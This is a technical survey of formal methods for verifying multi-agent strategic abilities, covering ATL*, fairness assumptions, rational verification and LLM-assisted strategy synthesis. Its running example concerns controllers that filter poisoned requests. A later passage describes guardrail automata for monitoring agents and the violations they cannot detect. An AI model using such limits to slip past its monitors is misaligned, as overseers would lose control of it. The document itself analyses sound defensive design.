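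### Restrictions that make the problem decidable

Under hierarchical observation, the agents can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as the next. If agent 1 sees everything that agent 2 sees, any two runs that look alike to agent 1 also look alike to agent 2, so the chain never extends beyond a single group of runs that look alike to agent 2. "Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall" (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves that decidability results for classes of multiplayer games, including hierarchical ones, carry over to ATL\*. It also covers ATL\* with strategy contexts, in which agents stay committed to earlier strategies.

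A writer that sees everything the reviewer sees, and also recognises poisoned requests, fits this pattern, but many sensible designs don't. For example, if the writer inspects the content of a request while the reviewer checks the sender's history, each sees something the other misses. Designers often add a second controller for this reason.

**Public actions** are another decidable case. Every agent sees every move, so the only private information is what each agent knew at the start, as in a card game where the players see every bet but not one another's hands. In the running example, whether a request is poisoned depends on x's move, so if that move is public, every agent can tell. The restriction suits auctions and negotiations better than attacks whose success depends on hiding a move.

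Limiting memory is the most common choice. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares strategies that depend only on the last k observations with strategies that use a fixed-size memory and a rule for updating it. The second kind is strictly more general. For example, an agent with one bit of memory can permanently record that it once saw an alarm, which is impossible for an agent that recalls only its last hundred observations.

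Real software has finite memory, but a negative answer under a chosen memory limit means only that no strategy within that limit works. A slightly larger memory might be enough. In some games, a winning strategy exists but requires infinite memory. If finite memory always sufficed for formulas such as ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok, an algorithm could decide them by trying finite-memory strategies one after another while also searching for a number of steps for which no strategy can keep ok true. One of the two searches would always succeed, but Dima and Ţiplea proved that no such algorithm exists.

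### Upper and lower approximations

Another option is to keep the question and accept that the answer will sometimes be inconclusive. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) approximates the memoryless problem from above and below with two easier ones. The upper approximation assumes that the coalition sees everything. If the coalition fails even then, it also fails with a partial view. The lower approximation works backwards as the ordinary algorithm does, but uses only steps that the coalition knows will succeed. If it finds that the coalition can reach its goal, a uniform strategy exists. When the two approximations agree, they solve the problem without any search through strategies.

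The upper approximation is enough to show that ⟨⟨w, r⟩⟩F done is false in wait for blind controllers, because the formula is false there even with full sight. The method is inconclusive for ⟨⟨w, r, x⟩⟩F done in bad with blind memoryless controllers. That formula is true with full sight and false without it, so the upper approximation gives "yes" and the lower one gives "no".

The article tests the method on a model of several voters and a coercer who tries to control how they vote. It compares the approximations with an exact check by MCMAS. MCMAS did well on a formula with no winning strategy and very badly on one where it had to find an existing strategy. This may be acceptable for a security property, where the hope is that the attacker has no strategy, but it is a poor result for anyone who wants to show that honest users can protect themselves.

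### Voting protocols

Voting has become the main test case because its requirements combine ability with secrecy. A voter should be able to check that the system counted their vote, but should not be able to prove to a coercer how they voted. The specification therefore includes what the coercer can observe of the election.

The STV family of tools looks for memoryless uniform strategies and has produced several voting studies. *STV+AGR* (2022) verifies groups of components separately instead of building one model of the whole system. Its authors tested it on a simple voting protocol with this formula:

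⟨⟨Voter₁⟩⟩G(¬pstatus₁ ∨ voted₁ = 1)

If pstatus₁ means that the coercer has punished the voter, the formula states that the voter can ensure they are punished only if they voted for candidate 1. The coalition has one member, so splitting the formula is trivial, as the article acknowledges. The test therefore doesn't establish how well the method handles agents with different views who have to coordinate.

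*STV+AGR* still lists the states of each component explicitly. *STV+Reductions* (2023) instead shrinks the model before checking it. According to the latter paper, practical verification of voting procedures remains out of reach, and the number of states prevents checking "anything but toy models".

A reduction is useful only if the smaller model gives the same answers. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) develops a test for this. Two models pass if every move in one has a matching move in the other, step by step, in a way that respects what each agent can see. The article applies the test to ThreeBallot, a paper voting system without cryptography in which each voter fills in three ballots and takes home a copy of one. Simplified models of the protocol satisfy the same ATL* formulas as the original, so MCMAS can handle more voters and candidates. However, someone first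 has to think of the simplification and prove that it passes the test.

### Natural strategies

Even a memoryless strategy can be absurdly complicated, with a separate instruction for each of a million states. Natural strategies exclude such plans by limiting the length of the description. As Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions*, define it, a natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and a move. The agent follows the first rule whose condition is true, and the last rule always applies. The plan in which the writer filters for the reviewer looks like this:

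- Writer: if bad, hold; otherwise, approve.
- Reviewer: approve.

The complexity of a strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions, and a coalition's total complexity is the sum over its members' strategies. If "otherwise" counts as one symbol, the writer's strategy has complexity 2 and the reviewer's has complexity 1. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k φ means that coalition A has a natural strategy of total complexity at most k that guarantees φ. Natural strategies can also have memory, in which case their conditions are regular expressions, patterns that describe a sequence of past states.

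For a fixed k, checking memoryless natural strategies takes polynomial time, but this is less encouraging than it sounds. An upper bound on the number of candidates is

(propositions + connectives)^(k²) × moves^k

With the five propositions of the running example, three logical connectives and two moves, this comes to about a billion for k = 3 and 4.5 quadrillion for k = 4. Few of these are sensible plans, and a person would probably write down the right one at once, so it is an obvious idea to try a language model for the search.

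### Letting a language model propose the strategy

Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, use a language model to search for strategies and a model checker to verify them. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, receives a game, a coalition, a goal and a bound k, and proposes a natural strategy. The VITAMIN model checker tests the strategy against every possible response by the outsiders. If the strategy fails but the goal is achievable under ordinary ATL, the language model gets feedback and another attempt. The system reports success only for strategies that pass the check, so a bad proposal wastes time but cannot produce a false guarantee, provided that the checker is correct.

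The researchers built a dataset of 4,211 games with formulas and tested the system on 1,411 of them. They report 92% accuracy. In 41 of the errors, the language model proposed a strategy that the checker rejected. In the other 72, it offered no valid strategy although a winning one existed under ordinary ATL. Some of those 72 may not be errors, because every winning strategy might have exceeded the bound k.

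The 92% figure excludes 51 cases in which the language model ran out of space for its answer. Counting these as failures lowers the figure to about 89%. The successes also include cases in which the language model correctly offered no strategy because no winning one existed. The ordinary ATL check would have settled those cases on its own, and much faster. A fairer measure of the language model's contribution would be the share of achievable goals for which it found a strategy.

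The article also compares running times with NatSTV, an existing tool for natural strategies:

| Tool | States | Coalition size | Largest k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatSTV | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.8 seconds |
| NatSTV | 10 | 3 | 8 | 96 seconds |
| NatSTV | 12 | 3 | 10 | 313 seconds |
| NatSTV | 14 | 3 | 10 | no answer in time |
| Language model and checker | 6 | 2 | 3 | 70 seconds |
| Language model and checker | 20 | 5 | 10 | 120 seconds |
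| Language model and checker | 50 | 11 | 100 | 200 seconds |

The language model takes longer on tiny games, but its running time grows much more slowly. The comparison overstates its advantage for two reasons. A language model's failure to find a strategy within the bound doesn't prove that none exists, whereas an exhaustive tool can prove this. Raising the complexity limit k also makes the exhaustive search harder but the language model's task easier, because a strategy of complexity 3 also satisfies a limit of 100.

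Every agent in these games sees everything, so the experiment tests the search for simple strategies rather than uniform ones. The method should extend to agents with a partial view, because memoryless checking already consists of guessing a strategy and testing it. One way would be to restrict each agent's conditions to propositions it can observe. The checker would then reject any proposal that gave a blind writer the rule "if bad, hold".

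## Restricting what outsiders may do

In every formula so far, the outsiders could make any available move at any time. The writer and the reviewer therefore can't guarantee done, because x can poison every request forever. A specifier who knows something about x can add an **assumption**, a restriction on how outsiders behave. The guarantee then holds only if outsiders respect the restriction, and a badly chosen assumption can make it worthless. In this section, all agents again see the current state.

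### The worst-case default

By default, a guarantee must hold even against outsiders who collude and know the coalition's strategies in advance. The person writing the specification therefore doesn't need to know what the outsiders want. The guarantee still holds if a cleverer attacker replaces an outsider, provided that the model includes every move the attacker can make.

The drawback is that many useful goals become unattainable. A coalition cannot guarantee any goal that needs an outsider's help, such as *done*, if the outsider can choose never to help.

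### Fairness

The mildest common restriction is that an outsider doesn't refuse forever. Alur and colleagues define a fairness constraint by naming an agent and, for each state, a set of that agent's moves, which may be empty. For x, let the set contain "submit a clean request" in wait and nothing in the other states. The constraint has two versions:

- **Weak fairness:** if, from some point on, the agent has the opportunity to make one of these moves at every step, it makes one infinitely often.
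- **Strong fairness:** if the agent has the opportunity infinitely often, it makes one of these moves infinitely often.

If x is strongly fair, ⟨⟨w, r⟩⟩F done is true in wait, because the controllers can approve in clean and hold in bad. Every poisoned request then leads back to wait, so x keeps getting opportunities to submit a clean request and must eventually submit one. The controllers approve it, and play enters done.

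If x is only weakly fair, the formula remains false. Suppose x poisons every request and the controllers always hold, so play alternates between wait and bad. In bad, x has no request to submit, so it loses its opportunity at every second step and weak fairness does not constrain it. Every run of the example is weakly fair, because play never stays in wait for two steps in a row.

Similarly, the train in the railway gate example can't guarantee that it will ever get in, because the controller may refuse every request. Alur and colleagues add a fairness constraint on the controller's move of granting a request. Under strong fairness, the controller must eventually grant a request if the train asks whenever it is outside. Under weak fairness, the controller can still deny every request, because each denial returns the train to a state where there is no request to grant. Weak fairness does prevent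 the controller from delaying the same request forever, because a delayed request stays pending.

Weak fairness is enough when the opportunity is always present. For example, at each step a scheduler can choose any program to run next, so weak and strong fairness both require it to choose every program infinitely often.

Neither version sets a deadline, so a strongly fair x may submit a million poisoned requests before the first clean one. Assuming that outsiders are fair also doesn't help a coalition guarantee safety. A breach happens after finitely many steps, so an outsider that can help cause one can still satisfy fairness by behaving fairly afterwards.

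Whether strong fairness is credible depends on what x represents. If x stands for the general public, we can reasonably expect a clean request sooner or later. If x chose at random, one would come with probability 1. But an attacker who wants to block the service has no reason to submit one.

Fairness constraints also make checking harder, though not always by much. Alur and colleagues give a polynomial bound for weak fairness, proportional to m² × w³ × ℓ, where m is the number of transitions, w the number of weak constraints and ℓ the length of the formula. Strong fairness makes the problem PSPACE-complete in general, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of constraints is bounded, and the running example needs only one.

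### Assumptions that the coalition can break

More generally, one can write an assumption as a temporal formula and put it in front of the goal, as in "assumption → goal". A natural attempt in the running example is "if clean requests keep coming, done is reached":

⟨⟨w, r⟩⟩(GF clean → F done)

This formula is true in wait, but one of the plans that make it true is "approve everything", which causes a breach at the first opportunity. If the first request is clean, play enters done. If it is poisoned, play enters breach and stays there. No more clean requests arrive, so the premise is false and the implication is true.

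*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win a match if no player on the team is injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player shortly before the end.

The remedy is to forbid breach outright, which gives the controllers' goal from the previous section:

⟨⟨w, r⟩⟩(G ¬breach ∧ (GF clean → F done))

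The strategy "approve everything" now fails, and the controllers have no other way to cheat. Whenever they hold, play returns to the wait state, where x can submit another clean request. If x keeps submitting clean requests, the controllers have to complete one.

The added requirement must stand outside the implication. If it is in the conclusion instead, as in GF clean → (G ¬breach ∧ F done), "approve everything" still satisfies the formula, because a breach makes the premise false.

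Adding G ¬breach works because breach is the only harmful way to end the stream of clean requests. If the writer could also shut down the intake, the specifier would have to forbid that too. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives a more general test, which is that the environment should be able to make the assumption true whatever the system does. GF clean fails this test because x can't submit anything once play is in done or breach. Strong fairness, GF wait → GF clean, passes because x can make it true by always submitting clean requests.

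Using strong fairness as the premise gives

⟨⟨w, r⟩⟩((GF wait → GF clean) → F done)

"Approve everything" does not satisfy this formula. After a breach, x has no further opportunities, so it has kept to the assumption and the controllers have failed.

Bloem and colleagues consider this test rather strong, and some reasonable assumptions fail it. In one of their examples, the assumption is that a client makes infinitely many requests but never repeats a request before the system grants it. An ordinary client behaves this way, but only if the system grants requests. If the system never grants any, the client cannot satisfy the assumption, so the system meets its specification by doing nothing.

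A less demanding alternative is to require that the system never prevent the environment from keeping the assumption. In GR(1), a popular class of specifications, a system may break its safety guarantees only after the environment has broken a safety assumption. This rules out the trick if the system must grant each request in the next step, because the first missed grant is a violation. If the system only has to grant each request eventually, the trick still works, because there is no single step at which it violates the guarantee.

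### When the assumption turns out to be false

The formula "assumption → goal" is a problem even for an honest coalition, because it requires nothing once the assumption is false. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that must work if fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If 100 or more arrive, the specification allows the system to stop serving every plane, though it would be better to ignore one plane or respond a little more slowly.

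One remedy is to reward the system for keeping its guarantee even when the assumption fails. The numbers in this table matter only as a ranking:

| Assumption | Guarantee | Plain implication | Error-resilient version |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 1 | 2 |
| kept | broken | 0 | 0 |
| broken | kept | 1 | 2 |
| broken | broken | 1 | 1 |

Other methods define this tolerance more precisely. A k-resilient system keeps its guarantees despite up to k violations of the safety assumptions between periods of normal behaviour, if those periods are long enough for it to recover. Robust synthesis also allows the system to violate its guarantees, as long as small violations of the assumptions by the environment cause only small violations of the guarantees.

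Robust ATL builds this kind of tolerance into its truth values. Gφ has one of five values, depending on whether φ holds always, always from some point on, infinitely often, at least once, or never. An implication is fully true only if its conclusion has at least as high a value as its premise.

For example, "if no request is ever poisoned, no breach ever happens", or G ¬bad → G ¬breach, holds in ordinary logic under any plan, including "approve everything". Suppose that x sends a single poisoned request and the controllers approve it. G ¬bad then has the second-highest truth value, because no request is poisoned from some point on. G ¬breach has the second-lowest, because ¬breach is never true again after the breach. The robust implication is therefore not fully true, so a single poisoned request is no longer enough to satisfy it when the breach is permanent.

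Even with a good assumption, a coalition may lack any strategy that guarantees its goal, and an ordinary synthesis tool then returns no strategy. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin developed best-effort synthesis for this case. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every behaviour of the environment that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy dominates it. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in ltlf* (2024) uses the same comparison to judge responsibility, since an agent whose strategy was not best-effort could have done better.

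Consider F done in the running example, with no assumption about x and the two controllers treated as one player:

| Plan | Reaches done if |
|---|---|
| Always hold | never |
| Approve everything | the first request is clean |
| Approve in clean, hold in bad | any request is clean |

The last plan dominates the other two and is best-effort. It fails only if x poisons every request, in which case no plan could reach done. The ATL formula is false and does not distinguish among the three plans.

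However, a best-effort strategy may fail, so it can't replace a guarantee in a safety case. It is also judged only by its stated goal, so if play could continue from breach to done, a best-effort strategy for F done might well pass through breach on the way.

Best effort can be combined with an assumption about the environment by comparing the agent's strategies only against environments that respect the assumption. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) does this for tasks that end after finitely many steps. It considers only environment strategies that keep the assumption true whatever the agent does, so the agent can't succeed by making the assumption false. If no such environment strategy exists, every agent strategy counts as best effort, because there is nothing to compare it against.

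### Opponents that can only block

Fairness restricts what an outsider does over an infinite run, whereas obstruction logics limit what it can do at each step. They describe a game on a graph in which one player, the traveller, moves from state to state while another, the demon, disables transitions. Each transition has a weight, and the total weight of the transitions the demon disables in a step cannot exceed a fixed limit.

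*On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) contrasts the original Obstruction Logic, in which removed transitions return as soon as the traveller has moved, with its own Strategic Deconstruction Logic, in which the demon removes transitions permanently.

To adapt the running example, suppose the traveller chooses the path instead of w, r and an honest user, and a saboteur takes the demon's role. Let the transitions from wait to clean and from clean to done each cost 2 to block. If the saboteur can spend 1 per step, the traveller can reach done in two steps. If it can spend 2, it can block the way to clean whenever play is in wait, and the traveller never reaches clean. The guarantee against the weaker saboteur includes a deadline, which fairness could not provide.

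The demon can be the defender. In an example from Catta and colleagues, the demon is a security engineer who wants to keep a user out of an administrative module. A budget of 2 is enough for the engineer to remove the transitions that lead to the module from the login stage and from the server. The formula then expresses what the engineer can guarantee, and the user, as the traveller, is the unrestricted outsider.

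Permanent removal helps a defender who can prepare. Suppose a server has two dangerous exits and the engineer can block one per step. With temporary blocking, an attacker who reaches the server always finds an exit open. With permanent removal, the engineer can remove one exit before the attacker arrives and the other on arrival. Permanent removal also makes checking harder, because the model changes during play. Model checking for Strategic Deconstruction Logic is PSPACE-complete.

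These logics suit opponents whose powers have known limits, such as an attacker who can jam only two links at once. They are less useful against x in its original form, because x does harm by submitting poisoned requests rather than by blocking anything.

### Components with requirements of their own

The outsider is often another component of the same system, with its own task. It won't necessarily help the others, but it also won't sabotage them if that means failing at its own task. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2007) shows how much this assumption changes in a classic computer science problem.

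Two programs share a resource, and a fair scheduler decides which of them runs at each moment. Each program requires that the two never use the resource at the same time, and that it eventually gets the resource if it asks. The designer must choose a condition that makes each program wait before using the resource. Chatterjee and Henzinger consider eight candidate conditions per program and compare three ways of posing the problem.

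Under full cooperation, the two programs form one coalition against the scheduler. A solution exists, but it is poor because the programs take strict turns, so each depends on the other to keep making requests. If the second program makes one request and never another, the first can wait forever.

Under full competition, each program must meet its requirements whatever the other does. No solution exists, because whenever the first program is using the resource, the second can start using it too, which violates the first program's requirement.

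**Assume-guarantee synthesis.** Let Φ₁ and Φ₂ be the two programs' requirements. There are three conditions:

- The first program ensures Φ₂ → Φ₁, whatever the second does.
- The second program ensures Φ₁ → Φ₂, whatever the first does.
- When both run as designed, Φ₁ and Φ₂ both hold.

It no longer counts against the first program if the second enters the critical section while the first is in it, because the second would violate its own requirement by doing so. Peterson's algorithm, a well-known protocol, is the only solution among the candidates. In it, each program raises a flag, gives the turn to the other, and waits only while the other's flag is up and it is the other's turn.

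The condition that both requirements hold together prevents the vacuity trap. Without it, two programs that both violated their requirements would satisfy both implications.

The method depends on the other component having a requirement and giving it priority, which is reasonable for two programs from the same designer. But in the running example, nobody has given x a requirement that it would fail to meet by sending poisoned requests. The solution concept is a kind of equilibrium between players with preferences, but the implications are ordinary temporal assumptions.

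### Agents with assumptions about one another

In these methods, one designer usually builds the components or has access to their strategies. *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) considers a manager who can't inspect the agents' strategies and may not fully control what they try to do. The agents could be machine-learning systems, for example. The manager gives each agent a task and some information about the others, then writes down the set of strategies that agent might choose from.

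Two kinds of expression describe these sets:

- Enforceₐ(φ) is the set of agent a's strategies that guarantee φ whatever the others do.
- Enforceₐ(φ, Θ) is the set of agent a's strategies that guarantee φ provided that every other agent uses a strategy from the set that Θ assigns to it.

The assumption Θ consists of expressions of the same kind, so assumptions can be nested. The writer may assume something about the reviewer's goal and about what the reviewer assumes about x. Agents may hold different assumptions about the same agent, and these assumptions may be false.

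In the running example, let "filter" mean approving in clean and holding in bad, and let "fair" be the formula GF wait → GF clean. Take the rules of the game as given. The manager might write:

| Agent | Goal | Assumption about the others |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | F done | The reviewer filters and x is fair |
| Reviewer | F done | The writer filters and x is fair |
| x | fair | None |

A breach can occur even when every agent meets its specification, although each line looks sensible. If the reviewer filters, the writer can reach its goal by approving everything, so approving everything belongs to the writer's set of strategies. By the same reasoning, it also belongs to the reviewer's set. If both choose it, the first poisoned request causes a breach.

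Aminof and colleagues define a model-checking problem to find such cases. The problem is to decide whether a global objective, such as G ¬breach, holds for every choice of strategies from the agents' sets. In this example it does not. If the manager instead requires the writer to filter unconditionally, G ¬breach and F done both hold for every permitted choice. The writer prevents the breach, and the reviewer's assumptions about the others are now true, so any strategy in its set leads to done.

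The check doesn't require knowledge of an agent's internal workings. For each expression, it builds an automaton that recognises the runs that at least one permitted strategy could produce. It then combines these automata with one that recognises runs violating the global objective. If there is no run that all the automata accept, the objective is guaranteed. This works because a strategy guarantees a goal under an assumption exactly if it guarantees "if the run is consistent with the assumption, the goal holds".

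The same automata can monitor agents while they run. A guardrail automaton, as Aminof and colleagues call it, reads the history round by round and raises an alarm when none of the agent's permitted strategies could have produced it. The agent's latest move is then the violation, because the history before it was still consistent with a permitted strategy. If the writer is required to filter requests and approves a poisoned one, the automaton flags the writer immediately, whatever the reviewer does.

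But the guardrail can't detect every violation. If the reviewer holds forever, done never happens, yet at every moment the reviewer could still approve a later request, so no finite history proves a violation. The guardrail also checks each agent only against its own specification. With the original table, both controllers could approve a poisoned request without raising an alarm, because their specifications wrongly allow it.

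A false assumption also releases an agent from its obligations, as a false antecedent does in a plain implication. If the writer breaks its rule and holds a clean request, the reviewer's assumption becomes false, and nothing the reviewer does after that counts as a violation. It is therefore safer to state essential safety duties without assumptions. The manager should also check that no assumed set of strategies is empty. For example, x has no strategy in Enforceₓ(GF clean), so if the manager assumed that x uses one, every strategy of the writer would qualify.

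Aminof and colleagues prove that model checking and the guardrail problem are both 2EXPTIME-complete, so they take doubly exponential time in the worst case. The same holds for deciding whether an agent's set contains any strategy and for constructing one. Ordinary LTL synthesis for one agent and its environment is already this hard, so nesting the assumptions adds no further exponential when the number of agents is fixed. Building the automata takes most of that time. Once a guardrail exists, monitoring takes one automaton step per round.

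The grammar excludes expressions that refer to themselves, as when the writer's assumption is the reviewer's exact set of strategies and the reviewer's assumption is the writer's. Enlarging one agent's set makes the other agent's task harder and can shrink the other agent's set, so repeated attempts to compute the two sets may oscillate. Even if a stable pair exists, there may be several, and the agents would have to agree on one.

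The framework also lets every strategy depend on all the moves of earlier rounds. Modeling a reviewer that can't tell a poisoned request from a clean one would require a different method, because the automata could count a run as permitted even if only a reviewer that could see every move could have produced it.

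## Assuming that outsiders pursue their own goals

To assume that x is fair, a specifier has to know something about how x behaves, but it is often easier to know what x wants. A customer who wants a request completed has a reason to submit a clean one, so the specifier doesn't have to assume separately that it will. In rational verification, the specifier therefore gives every agent a goal, written as a temporal formula, and checks a property only on the runs that can occur when all agents pursue their goals rationally. The result depends heavily on what "rationally" means. In this section, all agents again see the current state.

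### Properties of equilibria

The usual choice is Nash equilibrium, and *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) starts from it. As in the Strategy Logic formula earlier, a strategy profile (one strategy for each agent) is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Since each goal is either met or not, no agent whose goal fails in an equilibrium could achieve it by such a change. Rational verification is the problem of checking whether a property holds in some equilibrium, or in all of them.

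In the running example, suppose the writer and the reviewer want a request to go through without a breach, G ¬breach ∧ F done, and x wants F done. Done and breach are both final, so a run that reaches done never has a breach, and all three agents want the same thing. If the controllers approve in clean and hold in bad, and x submits a clean request, all three achieve their goals. These strategies form an equilibrium, so F done holds in some equilibrium.

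It fails in some of them. Suppose the writer w and the reviewer r hold forever while x keeps submitting clean requests. No agent achieves anything or can improve matters alone, because if w starts approving, r still holds, and x has no vote.

In an even worse equilibrium, w and r approve only poisoned requests, and x submits only poisoned requests. The first request causes a breach. If w held it instead, x would keep submitting poisoned requests and done would never happen. If x submitted a clean request, w and r would hold it. So even G ¬breach fails in some equilibrium, although every agent's goal rules out a breach.

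A property is safer if some agent both wants it and can guarantee it alone. If ⟨⟨a⟩⟩γ is true and γ is a's goal, then γ holds in every Nash equilibrium, because otherwise a would switch to the strategy that guarantees it. If the writer's goal were just G ¬breach, no equilibrium would contain a breach.

"Every equilibrium satisfies φ" is also true when a game has no equilibria. In the matching game from earlier, suppose player 1 wants the moves to match and player 2 wants them to differ. Whatever they choose, one of them loses and could win by switching moves. The game therefore has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies, and the claim is true for any φ. A specifier should check that an equilibrium exists before relying on a claim about all equilibria.

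### Agents that can change plans together

The three agents in the stalemate could all do better if they changed their strategies together. Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, assume that agents can make binding agreements, and they replace Nash equilibrium with the core. A coalition has a beneficial deviation from a profile if two conditions hold:

- Every member's goal fails under the profile.
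- The members have a joint strategy that achieves all their goals, whatever the other agents do in response.

The core is the set of profiles from which no coalition has a beneficial deviation. In the running example, all three goals fail in any profile that doesn't reach done. The three agents can then deviate together to reach done, because ⟨⟨w, r, x⟩⟩F done is true. If a profile reaches done, no agent's goal fails, so no coalition has a beneficial deviation. The core is therefore exactly the set of profiles that reach done, and both F done and G ¬breach hold in all of them.

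The second condition is an ordinary coalition guarantee, so ATL* can express the core. A property φ holds somewhere in the core if there is a set W of winners for which both of these are true:

- Some run satisfies φ and the goals of exactly the agents in W.
- For every non-empty group L of the remaining agents, ¬⟨⟨L⟩⟩(the goals of all members of L).

When goals are temporal formulas, the core is never empty, although the set of Nash equilibria can be. Suppose some coalition has a beneficial deviation from a given strategy profile. Once it deviates, its members achieve their goals whatever anyone else does, so they never need to change again. Each repetition adds agents to this secure group. Because there are finitely many agents, the process must stop, and it stops at a profile in the core.

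If a coalition can guarantee all its members' goals, at least one member achieves its goal in every core profile, but the others may not. Suppose agent 1 chooses between "up" and "down" and is satisfied with either, while agent 2 wants "up" and agent 3 wants "down". Agents 1 and 3 together can guarantee both their goals. But "up" is in the core, because agent 1 has no reason to switch to "down" to help agent 3.

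The core counts a deviation as beneficial only if it withstands every response, including responses that hurt the agents who make them. Gutierrez and colleagues give a game in which player 1 wins if both players choose a, player 2 wins if player 1 chooses a and player 2 chooses b, and both lose if player 1 chooses b. The profile in which both choose a is in the core. If player 2 switched to b, player 1 could make player 2 lose by also switching to b, though player 1 would gain nothing by doing so.

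Such threats do not prevent a deviation under the strong core. A coalition of losers may deviate if all its members win both when the other agents keep their strategies and against every response that leaves all the original winners winning. This definition excludes the profile above, but it can exclude every other profile too. The strong core is never empty with two or three agents, but it can be with four. The researchers found their four-agent example by automated search.

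The ordinary core can also be empty if agents care about average payoffs rather than yes-or-no goals. In another of their examples, three players can end up in one of three permanent outcomes:

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Who can force something better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 | Players 2 and 3 can force B |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | Players 1 and 3 can force Y |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 | Players 1 and 2 can force R |

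If they never settle on an outcome, each gets −1, so all three would rather move to one of the outcomes in the table. The ATL* formula for the core doesn't carry over directly to such games either, because what counts as an improvement now depends on the payoffs of the profile under discussion (Najib, 2026, *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*).

### The EVE tool and the cost of checking

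*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* presents the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), which takes a model, an LTL goal for each agent and a property to check. EVE can decide whether a Nash equilibrium exists, check whether the property holds in some equilibrium or in all of them, and construct the agents' strategies.

EVE first pairs the game with automata that track the agents' goals, much as the algorithm for ATL* does. It then goes through every possible set of winners. For each set, no losing agent may be able to win by deviating, so EVE removes the parts of the game where the others couldn't jointly prevent this. It then searches what remains for a run on which all the supposed winners win. The stalemate in the running example passes this test when the set of winners is empty, because the others can keep any single deviator from reaching done.

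The article illustrates the method with two robots that must cross a four-by-four grid to opposite corners without crashing. Each robot has to move at every step, so to let the other pass it needs two free squares to go back and forth between. In one arrangement of obstacles, only one robot has two such squares, and no equilibrium gets both robots across safely. In another, both robots have them, and a safe equilibrium exists. The researchers encode grids like these in the tool EVE and report that it compares favourably with other tools for rational verification.

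EVE lets strategies depend on the agents' moves as well as on the states. If strategies depend only on states, two models that behave identically step by step can have different Nash equilibria, so simplifying a model before checking it may change the result. ATL* can express properties of the core, so they don't have this problem, and tools that check ATL* formulas, such as the MCMAS extension for one-goal Strategy Logic, can check them too.

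| What to check | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|
| Whether a property holds in some or every Nash equilibrium | Doubly exponential |
| The same, with partial views and more than two agents | Undecidable |
| Whether a property holds somewhere or everywhere in the core | Doubly exponential |
| The same for the strong core | At most triply exponential |
| Whether one given deviation is beneficial (ordinary or strong core) | PSPACE-complete |

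These results are for goals in LTL. When each agent instead tries to maximize its average payoff, deciding whether an LTL property holds in some Nash equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, according to *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022). Much of the difficulty with LTL goals therefore comes from the goals rather than from the property being checked.

### Designing a system for rational agents

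A designer who controls only part of the system can also use the other agents' goals to choose a strategy for that part. *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) gives the example of two agents in a file-sharing network. Each wants to download infinitely often, which requires the other to upload, but neither has any interest in uploading. Neither can guarantee its goal if the other refuses to upload. But if agent 0 announces that it will upload in the first step and then always copy agent 1's previous action, agent 1 can download infinitely often only by uploading infinitely often, which gives agent 0 what it wants.

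In their formulation, the designer produces a strategy for the system and suggests one to each of the other agents. Two conditions must hold:

- If everyone follows the suggestions, the system achieves its goal.
- Once the system's strategy is fixed, the suggested strategies form an equilibrium among the other agents.

Researchers call this cooperative rational synthesis, because it relies on the agents accepting the suggested equilibrium. Fisman and colleagues compare the suggestion to a published technical standard. A programmer who implements the standard expects other programs to follow it too, so if the standard is an equilibrium, the programmer has no reason to depart from it. The problem's computational complexity is no higher than that of ordinary LTL synthesis.

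Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi introduced the non-cooperative form, in which the other agents receive no suggestions. The system's strategy must achieve its goal in every equilibrium that those agents might settle on. *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) describes the cooperative form as optimistic and the non-cooperative form as pessimistic.

The difference is large if x is an attacker. Suppose the designer controls both w and r, whose goal is to achieve done without a breach, and x is the only other agent.

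If x's goal is to reach done, both forms have a solution. The controllers approve clean requests and hold poisoned ones. Any best response by x then includes a clean request, so every equilibrium reaches done.

If x wants a breach, only the cooperative form has a solution. The designer can suggest the equilibrium from the Strategy Logic example, in which the controllers filter and x submits a clean request. Since x can't cause a breach when the controllers filter, it gains nothing by either accepting or refusing. Poisoning every request forever is also an equilibrium, and the controllers have no strategy that rules it out. The cooperative solution therefore depends on x following a suggestion that doesn't benefit it.

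A strategy can also satisfy the non-cooperative definition vacuously, by leaving the other agents without any equilibrium. *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) therefore requires that at least one equilibrium exist. If the system's possible strategies are already given, *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) defines the corresponding check of whether the system achieves its goal under every rational response to each strategy.

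### Agents that avoid dominated strategies

In an equilibrium, each agent's strategy fits those of the others. Bloem and colleagues find this unsatisfactory when separate teams build the components, because a solution is stable only if no other team changes anything.

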